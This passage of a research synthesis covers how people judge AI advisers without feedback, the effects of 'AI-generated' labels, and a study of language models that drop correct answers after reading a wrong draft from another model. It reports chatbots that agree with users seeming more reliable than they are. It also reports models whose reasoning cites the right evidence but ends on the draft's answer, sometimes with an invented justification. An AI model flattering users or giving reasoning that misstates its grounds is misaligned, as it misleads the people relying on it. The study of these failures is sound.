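Nearly all of this gap came from people who were confident in their first answer. The truth's advantage was only about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident, but about 17 points at 90% confidence, mainly because people who were right were harder to mislead when they were confident. The result is exploratory, and part of it may come from the model occasionally giving up on a false claim. When those few conversations were excluded, the overall advantage narrowly missed statistical significance, although its link with confidence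 became stronger.

Such confidence protects few correct answers. Participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of all first answers were both confident and right. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who considered themselves experts in physics, logic or probability were not.

People who saw only a one-line hint were no more likely to adopt true claims than false ones. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, among people who got no feedback, those who saw only a hint adopted 25% of true claims and 32% of false ones, while those who had a conversation adopted 81% of true claims and 48% of false ones. People apparently needed to hear the argument to find fault with it.

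Yet people who had resisted an unhelpful adviser's false claims were no less likely to follow it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

### Learning from agreement alone

Without feedback, the helpful and unhelpful advisers looked much the same. Each participant got two of the first four questions right and two wrong. The helpful adviser agreed with their right answers and disagreed with their wrong ones, and the unhelpful adviser did the opposite. Both advisers therefore agreed with participants twice and disagreed twice, on questions participants felt sure about.

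In ordinary use, the rate of agreement can carry some information. On two-option questions, if a person is right on a share s of questions, the adviser is right on a share p, and their errors are independent, then

agreement rate = sp + (1 − s)(1 − p)

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser right 80% of the time | Agreement with an adviser right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
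| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who knows the subject well agrees noticeably more often with the better adviser, but someone who is guessing agrees with both half the time and can't use agreement to tell them apart, however many answers they see. Jones and colleagues' participants got 49% of the original questions right in the first two experiments, so they could have learned almost nothing from agreement even if the researchers hadn't balanced it.

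People can respond better to differences in advisers' accuracy when they know something about the task themselves. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) had 46 people judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. The researchers adjusted the task so that people were right about 71% of the time. Each of four recorded advisers was right on either 80% or 60% of trials. Even participants without feedback let the more accurate advisers influence them more, although their stated trust in the two kinds of adviser didn't differ significantly.

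Pescetelli and Yeung attribute this to people using their confidence in their own answers to judge the adviser. If someone is sure of an answer and the adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong, but if they are guessing, the disagreement is only weak evidence of that. This works when people's confidence tracks their accuracy and when the adviser's errors are independent of theirs.

A second experiment with another 46 people separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser agreed with participants 80% of the time but was right only 60% of the time, because it tended to share their mistakes. Without feedback, participants' stated trust depended on agreement rather than accuracy, and agreement also had a larger effect on how much advice influenced them. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, similarly found that people without feedback preferred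 advisers who agreed with them in a task about dates, while people with feedback overwhelmingly preferred accurate ones. A chatbot that repeats common misconceptions or tends to agree with its users would therefore seem more reliable than it is.

People who know a little about a subject can also recognize a bad adviser. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people estimated the years of historical events and adapted to their advisers without feedback. Someone who doesn't know when the US Constitution was signed can still tell that 1450 is far too early. People don't have this kind of clue when choosing between two plausible options, and a chatbot can make a poor answer sound reasonable.

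### Which tasks give feedback

Programmers often find out within seconds that a model's code is wrong, because it crashes or fails a test. But code can also run and return wrong results or leave a security hole, so programmers learn more about a model's obvious errors than about its subtle ones.

People have a much harder time learning from experience whether a model's health advice is reliable. Someone whose rash clears up after they follow a chatbot's advice can't tell whether it would have cleared up anyway, and a diet's effects may take years to appear. A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until there is a dispute. For many historical questions, no later event will show that an answer was wrong, so readers can find out only by checking.

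*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, describes users gradually adjusting their trust through repeated experience. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on users finding out when they have been misled. Their experiments covered only five conversations in a single session and did not pay participants for right answers, so people might learn more over months of use. They might also receive hundreds more answers without finding out which were wrong.

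People carry their beliefs about an AI system from one kind of task to another, so trust they gain on tasks with feedback may extend to tasks without it. A programmer who has seen a model's code work for months has good reason to trust its code, but has learned much less about the quality of its medical advice. None of the four experiments tested such a change of subject.

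## Whether labels that say "made with AI" protect readers

People who get no feedback and don't check an answer need some other sign that it might be wrong. Lawmakers and social media companies have proposed a simple notice that AI produced the text or image. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that most of their American participants wanted such labels, and 62% expected labels to make them believe headlines less. The labels did lower belief, but that doesn't necessarily help readers, because they may also stop believing things that are true.

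### What a label can state

Labels differ in what a reader can learn from them:

| What the reader learns | Example |
|---|---|
| AI was involved | "AI-generated" |
| How much AI was involved | "A journalist wrote this, and AI improved the style" |
| What supports the text | "5 of 5 claims verified", with a list of sources |
| How reliable it is | "False", or "This image could mislead people" |

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *process-based* labels, which describe how content was made, from *harm-based* labels, which address its potential to mislead. Labels in use often combine the two, such as one on Chinese social media that translates as "Content Suspected to be AI-Generated, Please Discern Carefully".

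In the earlier example, readers believed 70% of true items and 40% of false ones, a discernment of 30 points. A label could leave that gap as it was or widen it:

| | True items believed | False items believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Label lowers belief in everything | 62% | 32% | 30 points |
| Label lowers belief in false items only | 70% | 32% | 38 points |

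An experiment that showed people only false items would produce the same drop from 40% to 32% with either label, even though only one of the labels improves discernment.

### Headlines

In Altay and Gilardi's first study, 1,976 Americans saw 16 news items laid out like Facebook posts, eight true and eight false. Each headline had two versions, the original and one that ChatGPT had written from the article. Some participants saw no labels. Others saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all the ChatGPT headlines, on half of them, or on a mixture of ChatGPT and human headlines. A final group saw the false headlines labelled as false. Half the participants rated accuracy on a six-point scale, and the other half rated how likely they were to share each item.

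The AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points, with about the same effect on true and false headlines. When human-written headlines wrongly carried the label, their ratings for accuracy and sharing together fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison, and the fall tended to be larger for true headlines. Without any labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, and the AI label did not improve their ability to tell the two apart.

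The "false" label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.58 points, nearly three times as much as the AI label did. It appeared only on false headlines and did not significantly change ratings of the true ones, so discernment, the gap between the two sets of ratings, rose from 1.32 points to roughly 1.9. But someone has to check a headline before labelling it false, whereas a platform can apply an AI label without knowing whether the headline is true.

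Labelling only some items may lead readers to trust the unlabelled ones more, as earlier research found for fact-checkers' labels on false news. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect from AI labels. In their study, people who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals, so the label roughly cancelled the credibility that ChatGPT's wording had added.

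### How much of the work AI did

A reader who sees "AI-generated" has to guess what it means. In their second study, Altay and Gilardi gave some of their 3,003 American and British participants a definition. Without a definition, the label lowered ratings for accuracy and sharing by 0.11 points. It lowered them by a similar amount when participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label had no significant effect when participants read that AI had only polished a journalist's text, or had written a first draft from the journalist's sources.

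People evidently assume that "AI-generated" means AI did everything, though this kind of story is uncommon at major news organisations. Defining the label can correct that assumption and stop readers from unfairly penalising a journalist who used AI for editing. But the definition doesn't help readers judge whether the story is true.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, also found that readers' ratings depended on how much a language model had contributed. They asked 69 people with expertise in machine learning to rate research abstracts that were written by humans, written by humans and then edited by a model, or written entirely by a model. Readers rated the edited abstracts highest and the fully generated ones lowest. A yes-or-no AI label would put these two groups in the same category.

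Some readers in that experiment learned who had written each abstract, and others had to guess. The guessers could not reliably identify the model's work, but their guesses still affected their ratings. Leaving out a label therefore doesn't stop readers from judging a text by who they think wrote it, and they may suspect the wrong texts.

### Health posts

Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, tested an AI label on health information. Each of the 800 Chinese participants rated four items: a true news story, a false news story, a true advertisement and a false advertisement. Half the participants saw the notice "Content generated by AI" with a yellow warning sign.

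The label had no significant overall effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. Li and Yang conclude that it can slightly increase both the perceived accuracy and the sharing of misinformation, but only the sharing result has clear statistical support. The label's effect on sharing differed significantly between true and false items, while its effect on perceived accuracy did not. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the label produced only nonsignificant reductions for true items. If the increases for false items and the reductions for true items were both real, the label would have made discernment slightly worse.

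Li and Yang filled the labelled group first and recruited the unlabelled group afterwards, so differences between the groups could have affected a result this small. The AI label was also correct only on the false items, which ChatGPT or a similar tool had written. The true items came from real sources with named authors, and readers who noticed signs of human authorship in them may have ignored the label.

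### Misleading images

Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels on images lowered belief more consistently. In two experiments, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

Wittenberg and colleagues report the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 standard deviations moves an average reader to about the 44th percentile of readers who saw no label.

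| Label | Change in belief (standard deviations) | Average reader's new percentile |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" (first experiment) | −0.14 | 44th |
| "False" (first experiment) | −0.23 | 41st |
| "Manipulated" (first experiment) | −0.27 | 39th |
| AI-generated and could mislead people (second experiment) | −0.34 | 37th |

The "manipulated" label reduced belief significantly more than the "AI-generated" label did. In the second experiment, the statement about AI and the warning that the image could mislead people each lowered belief, and their combined effect was about the sum of their separate effects.

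Every image in these experiments was misleading, so the results can't show whether AI labels improve discernment. Labels may still help more with images than with text, because people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, and an AI-generated picture doesn't provide that evidence. With text, the source matters less directly, since a sentence about a bridge closing on Monday can be true whether a reporter or a language model wrote it.

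Even on images, the label can mislead, because readers who discount an AI-generated illustration may also discount the true story it accompanies. Researchers could measure how often this happens by showing people true posts with AI-generated images.

### Persuasive messages

Many people worry more about AI-written arguments that change voters' minds than about single false claims. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a label weakens such arguments. They asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, on a scale from 0 to 100, both before and after reading a message in favour of it. GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that it was a human policy expert,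 and told a third nothing about the author.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label did not significantly change support compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) or with the human label (−1.04 points, −2.89 to 0.80). The first interval makes it unlikely that the AI label removed more than about a fifth of the messages' effect. Labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them.

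In the AI-label group, 94.6% of participants believed that AI had written the message, so most had not missed the label. Older participants did respond about 3 points less well to the AI label than to the human one.

Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in GPT-4o's drafts, so the experiment had no false messages and could not test whether the label helps readers reject them. The label also used the phrase "expert AI model", which suggests more competence than an ordinary AI notice does.

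*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier studies, reports mixed results on AI labels. In one study, people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the same text was labeled as written by AI rather than by a human, especially if the supposed human was an expert. In another, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice. In a third, the label had hardly any effect when the messages matched the reader's personality.

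The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A reader can rate an argument as weaker because AI wrote it and still end up supporting the policy more. The radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but they relied on it just as much. Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed, which is better evidence of influence than asking people how persuasive a message was.

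The results for headlines are also closer to this null result than they look. Labels lowered perceived accuracy on the six-point scale by 0.21 points in Altay and Gilardi's first study and 0.12 in their second, or about 4 and 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Gallegos and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of 3 points. The messages in their study also gave reasons that readers could weigh, while readers have little besides the source by which to judge a headline.

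### When an AI label makes people rely more

In those experiments, the alternative to AI was a professional writer or no stated author. People may respond differently when the alternative is someone like themselves. In Osaka, Fu and Hanaki had 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimate what percentage of each a human had written. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had written some of the articles in part or in full. After giving a first estimate, 45 students saw an estimate from ChatGPT and 42 saw one from another student, and all of them could then revise their own.

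On average, students moved their own estimates 59% of the way toward ChatGPT's but only 33% of the way toward a fellow student's (weights of advice of 0.592 and 0.326). Yet the two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate, missing the true percentage by about 28 points on average.

The greater reliance on ChatGPT did no harm overall. The average error fell from 29.7 points to 26.6 in the group advised by ChatGPT, and from 28.7 to 27.3 in the group with student advisers. The final estimates were more accurate than either the first estimates or the advice, probably because combining two imperfect estimates cancels some of their errors. Students who gave their peers' advice a weight of only a third missed some of that benefit.

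However, students gained more from ChatGPT than from a peer only when the advice was good, and they were less likely to improve with ChatGPT than with a peer when it was poor. They had given more weight to ChatGPT's estimates, whether they were good or bad.

In 2025, Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students and added linguists as advisers.

| Adviser in 2025 | Average weight of advice | Average error of the advice |
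|---|---|---|
| Linguists | 0.551 | 30.8 points |
| ChatGPT | 0.505 | 27.8 points |
| Students from earlier sessions | 0.322 | 28.4 points |

The students who received advice relied most on the linguists, whose estimates were the least accurate. Fu and Hanaki don't treat this as a fair comparison of advisers, because the student advisers could earn money for accuracy and the linguists could not. But the students receiving the advice knew only who had given it, and they gave worse estimates more weight because those estimates came from a respected source.

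ChatGPT's estimates differed from the students' in content as well as in source, so this experiment did not isolate the effect of the label. Fu and Hanaki cite another experiment in which people were more likely to use the same advice when it was labelled as AI than when it was attributed to peers. Another study they cite found no general preference for AI over peers in numerical estimates. The Osaka task may also have made people more willing to use ChatGPT's advice, because they could easily assume that a language model is good at recognising machine-written text.

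So the effect of an AI label depends on who readers would otherwise expect to have written the text. They believe AI less than they believe a journalist, but may rely on it more than on a classmate.

### Showing what supports a text

Zhang and colleagues tried telling readers what evidence supported a text instead of who or what wrote it. They asked 81 people to rate three short academic texts, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were accurate and others contained fluently written fabrications, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in Chinese history. Each person saw one text with no label, one with an AI banner, and one with a list of sources and an indicator of how many claims had support.

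| What readers saw | False texts | True texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Support indicator | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without a label, readers could not tell the true texts from the false ones. With the indicator, they separated them clearly.

Zhang and colleagues say the AI banner lowers the scores of all texts, but in their averages, true texts scored higher with the banner than without it. The assignment of topics may explain this. The true text without the banner was always about quantum computing, while the true texts with the banner were about silk or matcha, and the false text with the banner was about quantum computing. A difference in how believable the topics were could look like an effect of the banner. Altay and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence about AI labels because they were larger and showed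 the same stories with and without labels.

The same problem affects the indicator, because its only false text was about matcha. Still, the gap of 4.15 points is large, because readers who followed the indicator were bound to be right. It always showed strong support for true texts and none for false ones.

The earlier rule for hedges and explanations, gap = d(r − w), also applies here. Every true text had a good score (*r* = 1) and no false text did (*w* = 0), so the gap in ratings equaled the score's full effect, 4.15 points.

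The rule also explains why AI labels improve discernment so little. Suppose labeling an item as AI-written lowers belief in it by 8 percentage points. If AI wrote 60% of false items and 20% of true ones, average belief would fall by 4.8 points for false items and 1.6 for true ones, and discernment would improve by 3.2 points. If AI wrote the same share of both, discernment would not change. In Altay and Gilardi's first study, ChatGPT had written half of the true headlines and half of the false ones, so the AI label could have improved discernment only if people had reacted to it more strongly on false headlines, and they did not.

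### How a real support indicator would perform

Participants never saw a working indicator, because the researchers set each one by hand to match the truth. Zhang and colleagues also built an automatic version. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits an answer into separate factual claims.
2. The system searches the web for each claim and takes the top three results.
3. Each result gets a weight *w*, which is the site's reputation (from 0.1 for sites such as Reddit to 1 for government sites and Wikipedia) multiplied by the cube of the share of the claim's key terms that it contains. A result with half the terms keeps only an eighth of its weight.
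4. The system generates five answers to the question and calculates *P*, the share of pairs that contradict each other.

The score combines these figures:

D = (1 − P) × tanh[ (1/5) × Σ (Σ w)^1.2 ]

The inner sum adds up the weights of the sources for one claim, and the outer sum adds up the claims. The tanh function keeps the result between 0 and 1. An answer scores well if many reputable pages match its claims and the model gives consistent answers when asked again.

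The researchers tested this on 200 answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A stronger model judged 41 of them wrong. The researchers measured performance as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The full score reached 0.535, compared with 0.47 for the web evidence alone and 0.60 for the consistency check alone.

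Web evidence did badly partly because many web pages support popular misconceptions. People who checked the chatbot's plant-biodiversity answer in Yazan and colleagues' experiment could have the same problem. Checking whether a model's answers are consistent helps when the model is guessing, but not when it makes the same mistake every time.

If the automatic scores follow bell curves, 0.535 corresponds to giving a good mark to about 60% of true texts and 55% of false ones. The gap in readers' ratings would then be 4.15 × 0.05, or about 0.2 points. A good mark might also make false texts more convincing. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their result with readers as an upper bound. It shows that people will use evidence about truth when they get it, but producing that evidence automatically is still hard. The system also took 17 to 26 seconds per answer, too long for ordinary conversation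 with a chatbot.

### Do labels make people check?

An AI label could protect readers indirectly by prompting them to look for evidence. Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to seek more information about the post they had seen. The "AI-generated" label made no significant difference in either experiment. In the second, a label stating only that the image had been edited or digitally altered reduced interest in finding out more by 0.17 standard deviations. Some participants may have felt the label had already settled the question.

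In the earlier formula for adoption with access to evidence, a(1 − vq), these labels lower *a*, the share of people who would accept the falsehood unchecked, without raising *v*, the share who check. But the survey measured only what people said they would do, and they might act differently.

Altay and Gilardi describe a 2023 experiment by Toff and Simon in which an AI label made news articles seem less trustworthy, but the effect was much smaller when the label came with a list of the sources the AI had used. Toff and Simon did not vary whether the articles were true. Their result could mean that readers judged the evidence for themselves, or that the mere presence of a list reassured them, as links to sources reassured some people in the Theta experiment. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to assign the label and the sources independently, use both true and false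 articles, and record who opened the sources.

### What the law requires

Labelling laws mostly concern whether AI made or altered the content. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, requires labels on certain kinds of AI-generated or manipulated content. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in September 2024, covers "clear, conspicuous" disclosures for AI-generated images, video and audio, according to Wittenberg and colleagues. Li and Yang report that Chinese regulations call for wording such as "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" in a corner of the screen, in text at least 20 pixels high or covering at least 0.3% of the screen.

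These process-based labels tell readers how a text was made, so a text can comply with a labeling law and still be false. That isn't a failure of the laws if they are meant to let people know when they are dealing with AI. Gallegos and colleagues make a similar point, that transparency can be worth having even if it doesn't make AI-written messages less persuasive.

The experiments only partly match the legal duties. Altay and Gilardi's plain notice resembles what the laws require, but they applied it to text, which Wittenberg and colleagues do not list among the media covered in California. The phrase "expert AI model" in Gallegos and colleagues' study is more impressive than any description these duties seem to require. The "AI-generated" label that Wittenberg and colleagues put on images comes closest to a Californian disclosure. It made people somewhat less likely to believe misleading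 posts, but the experiment included no true posts, so it could not measure how much such a disclosure would reduce belief in accurate ones.

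## How a wrong message makes a language model abandon a correct answer

The receivers in the experiments on checking, feedback and labels were people. In some software, the receiver is a second language model, which reviews a first model's draft answer and writes the final version. The second model often has its own evidence, such as retrieved documents or a description of the database it has to search. Gong and colleagues tested whether it uses a good draft and relies on the evidence instead when the draft is bad.

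### Drafts shown and hidden

The experiments used 750 questions from five benchmarks. BIRD tests the ability to write database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA test the ability to combine facts from several passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts in the main experiment. The models that received drafts were GPT-4o-mini itself and four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-plus.

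Each receiver answered with the draft shown and with it hidden, and did so both with and without evidence. These are the average scores for GPT-4o-mini as receiver, with partial credit on the three multi-passage benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Wrong drafts | No evidence: draft hidden / shown | With evidence: draft hidden / shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 61% | 4.7 / 31.3 | 38.7 / 40.0 |
| LBMusique | 44% | 14.6 / 52.5 | 46.2 / 53.9 |
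| 2WikiMultihopQA | 13% | 25.7 / 72.3 | 52.4 / 74.1 |
| HotpotQA | 50% | 33.1 / 67.4 | 72.9 / 67.2 |
| DROP | 18% | 14.2 / 86.0 | 63.6 / 86.8 |

Evidence raised the score by 27 to 49 points when the draft was hidden, but only by about 9 points on BIRD and less than 2 on the other four benchmarks when the draft was visible. Some of this difference is harmless, because evidence adds little to a draft that is already right. The HotpotQA result is worrying because GPT-4o-mini scored 72.9 from the evidence alone but 67.2 when it also saw the draft, about the same as it scored from the draft without any evidence.

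The receivers in these experiments had ideal evidence, either passages known to contain the answer or a full description of the database. Receivers in real systems often have less complete search results, so they would solve fewer questions alone and have more to gain from a draft.

### How many correct answers the drafts overturned

With evidence and no draft, the five receivers answered 2,667 items correctly, counting each question once per receiver. Showing them the draft turned 297 of these answers (11.1%) from right to wrong. Across the 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark, the rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 32% for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

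Well over half of the drafts were right, so the 11.1% figure understates the danger of a wrong one. On the 92 BIRD questions with wrong drafts, GPT-4o-mini got 17 right with the draft hidden and 6 with it shown. It lost 11 of the 17 correct answers (65%) and gained no new ones.

Gong and colleagues use the term *answer substitution* for when a receiver that would have been right alone switches to the specific wrong answer in the message. They examined all 82 correct-to-wrong changes in two sets of results. The first covered GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Kimi and an additional receiver, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on HotpotQA, and the second covered GPT-4o-mini on LBMusique. In 77 of the 82 changes (94%), the new answer matched the one in the message.

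Two models can also make the same mistake by coincidence. Gong and colleagues assume this would happen at most 20% of the time, but they did not measure it, and the true figure may be higher. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) reports results from competition mathematics problems where every candidate solution given to a model was wrong. On one set of problems, 84.5% of the model's wrong answers matched a candidate when it had seen the candidates, compared with 37.1% when it had not. On a second set, the figures were 89.2% and 50.6%. These were hard problems with common wrong answers, so coincidences should be rarer on questions that the receiver can solve alone. Even the higher chance rate, 50.6%, is far below 94%.

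### Why help and harm cancel

Message value with evidence averaged −0.6 percentage points over all 25 combinations (95% confidence interval −4.1 to +3.3). The effects were large in both directions when the questions were split by whether the draft was right. The table below gives GPT-4o-mini's scores on two benchmarks. Its last column covers a third version of the message, in which another model had reversed the draft's conclusion.

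| Benchmark and draft | No draft | Original draft | Conclusion reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, draft wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA, draft right | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| LBMusique, draft wrong | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |
| LBMusique, draft right | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |

On HotpotQA, correct drafts raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only 5 points, because it already scored 90.8 on those questions. Wrong drafts lowered its score by 20 points. On LBMusique, correct drafts raised the score by 22 points. The score on questions with wrong drafts was already low, so those drafts could lower it only a little.

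The LBMusique result is partly due to GPT-4o-mini being both drafter and receiver. By these scores, both were right on about 38% of the questions, compared with 24% if their errors had been independent. So when the draft was wrong, the receiver would usually have been wrong without it. The simple formula for message value leaves out this overlap, which is much larger here than in Berger and colleagues' data on people.

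The stronger receivers lost more from the drafts. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-4o-mini could solve 67 of the 120 questions alone, and the drafts raised its score by 21.8 points. GLM-5 could solve 100 alone, and the same drafts lowered its score by 7.8 points. Excluding DROP, message value was significantly negative in 13 of the 20 combinations and significantly positive in four.

The near-zero average depends on which model drafts for which. Most of these receivers were reviewing a weaker model's work. When the more capable GPT-5.4 drafted for GPT-4o-mini, the drafts raised the receiver's score by 29.3 points on LBMusique but only 2.3 on HotpotQA, where it needed less help. Better drafters made fewer errors, but receivers still abandoned some correct answers when a draft was wrong.

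### Is it the wrong answer that does the damage?

A draft might cause errors whatever it concludes, either because it makes the prompt longer or because it leads the receiver to think again. Gong and colleagues tested this by having the editing model reverse the drafts' conclusions. When right conclusions were changed to wrong ones, GPT-4o-mini's score on HotpotQA fell from 96.0 to 57.0, well below the 90.8 it reached with no draft. When wrong conclusions were corrected, the score rose from 37.0 to 66.7. Scores moved in the expected direction in all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark tested.

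The editing model had also rewritten the reasoning to fit the new conclusion. In a stricter version, Gong and colleagues took correct drafts and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it, so the reasoning supported one answer and the draft ended with another. On LBMusique, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 12 of 48 correct answers and DeepSeek 13 of 51, but Kimi only 3 of 49. On HotpotQA, the rates were 11%, 13% and 2%. On BIRD, the edit changed one answer out of 113. The conclusion therefore has some effect by itself, but the models usually kept the correct answer when the reasoning still supported it. By comparison, the people who read Theta's self-contradictory explanations agreed with about 70% of the wrong answers.

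A second control, which gave the receiver another attempt without any new information, showed that thinking again does not explain the damage. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini changed 17 answers from right to wrong when the second attempt included the draft, compared with 2 when it did not. In a similar test on 400 HotpotQA questions, it got 34 questions wrong only with the draft and 14 wrong only without it.

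Letting the models commit to an answer before they saw the draft did not help either. People who answer first tend to stick to their answers, but these models gave up correct answers about as readily as when they had not answered first. Changing the name of the draft's source also made no detectable difference.

None of these controls used a draft about an unrelated problem, but *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* reports that solution fragments from such problems lowered a model's accuracy by 16 points compared with a fresh attempt. Of the model's 192 wrong answers in that condition, 104 matched an answer in the unrelated text. Part of the accuracy lost to a wrong draft may therefore come from having any other solution in the prompt. That can't explain the effect of reversing a message's conclusion, because both versions discuss the same question at roughly similar length.

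### Citing the right evidence and following the error

Gong and colleagues found that asking four models to reason step by step did not reliably protect them against naturally occurring errors. The instruction should have helped if receivers were simply overlooking their evidence. The paper's main text and appendix differ on how often models abandoned correct answers on HotpotQA. The main text reports modest reductions for two models, while the appendix reports almost no change for three models and a rise from 15% to 32% for GPT-5.4. No reduction was statistically significant in either account. On LBMusique, Kimi abandoned 14 of 15 correct answers without the instruction and 10 of 18 with it, while GPT-4o-mini abandoned all nine of its correct answers in both conditions.

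GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 were told to think step by step, but they wrote no substantive reasoning in 76% and 87% of the cases where they followed a wrong draft, so this was hardly a test of their reasoning. DeepSeek and Kimi always wrote substantive reasoning in such cases. In 97% of DeepSeek's cases and all of Kimi's, the reasoning cited the relevant evidence and then ended with the draft's answer.

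One question was when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa at football. The passages listed a league win in March 2005 and a cup win in December 2010. DeepSeek gave the 2010 date when it worked alone. When it was given a draft that said 2005, it quoted the sentence about the last league win, called this the most recent victory and left out the cup match. Kimi was asked to name the larger area whose most populated island contains a certain church. It wrote down the expected answer, Macaronesia, but then chose the draft's answer, the Canary Islands. It justified this by calling the Canary Islands the "primary archipelagic grouping" in the text, although that phrase does not appear in the evidence.

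Some of these questions can be read in more than one way. The Canary Islands, for example, are also a larger area that contains the island. When DeepSeek was asked for the spouse of the leading lady in *Gone with the Wind*, it working alone named the actress's husband, Laurence Olivier. After reading a draft, it named the fictional Rhett Butler. The director question from the start of this reference is also ambiguous, because the evidence describes both men as American in some sense. In such cases, the draft may have changed how the model interpreted the question rather than how it weighed the evidence.

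For 59 of 60 traces, two annotators agreed on whether the model had used relevant evidence. They could not agree reliably on whether it had noticed a conflict and accepted the wrong message anyway, or had reasoned that there was no conflict. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what determines its answer. Still, the traces show that the evidence had reached the model's reasoning, so supplying more of it would probably not have prevented these errors.

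### When removing a suspect draft pays

A developer could have another model inspect each draft and remove those that look wrong. Removing a wrong draft gains accuracy, and removing a right one loses it. Let

- G be the average gain from removing a wrong draft,
- L the average loss from removing a right one,
- π the detector's *precision*, the share of removed drafts that really are wrong.

Removal improves accuracy on average when πG > (1 − π)L, which means

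π > L / (L + G)

On BIRD, removing wrong drafts raised accuracy by 10.9 points on the questions that had them, while removing every draft lowered accuracy across all 150 questions by 1.3 points. Removal must therefore have lowered accuracy by about 20.7 points on the 58 questions with right drafts. The break-even precision, the share of removed drafts that must be wrong for removal to leave accuracy unchanged, is then 20.7 / (20.7 + 10.9), or about 66%. The same calculation for 2WikiMultihopQA gives 25.4 / (25.4 + 1.7), or about 94%.

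Gong and colleagues also tried an actual detector, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it flagged a draft, GPT-4o-mini answered without it.

| Benchmark | G | L | Break-even precision | Detector's precision | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 10.9 | 20.7 | 66% | 92% | +6.0 |
| LBMusique | 6.7 | 18.9 | 74% | 81% | +1.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 1.7 | 25.4 | 94% | 35% | −1.2 |

Accuracy rose on the two benchmarks where the detector beat the break-even point, and it fell on the third. These results fit the formula, but the changes are small for samples of this size, so they are only weak evidence for it.

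The detector did badly on 2WikiMultihopQA mainly because wrong drafts were rare there. It removed 7 of the 16 wrong drafts (44%) and 13 of the 104 right ones (12.5%). To break even, it would have had to flag wrong drafts at about 97 times the rate of right ones, so that about 94% of the drafts it removed were wrong. On BIRD, where most drafts were wrong, 1.2 times the rate would have been enough. The 94% is a rough figure because it depends on the 1.7-point gain from removing wrong drafts, which was measured on 16 questions. With BIRD's gain of 10.9 points, the break-even would be 70%.

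Giving flagged questions to a different model, without the draft, worked better than having GPT-4o-mini answer them without the draft. It raised accuracy by 9.3 points on BIRD and 7.5 on LBMusique. Some of the replacement models were stronger than GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4.1-mini, which is about as accurate on BIRD as GPT-4o-mini, also recovered 17.4 points on the questions with wrong drafts, compared with 10.9 when GPT-4o-mini answered without the draft. GPT-4o-mini had written those drafts, so it tended to get these questions wrong, and another model of similar ability had a better chance of getting them right.

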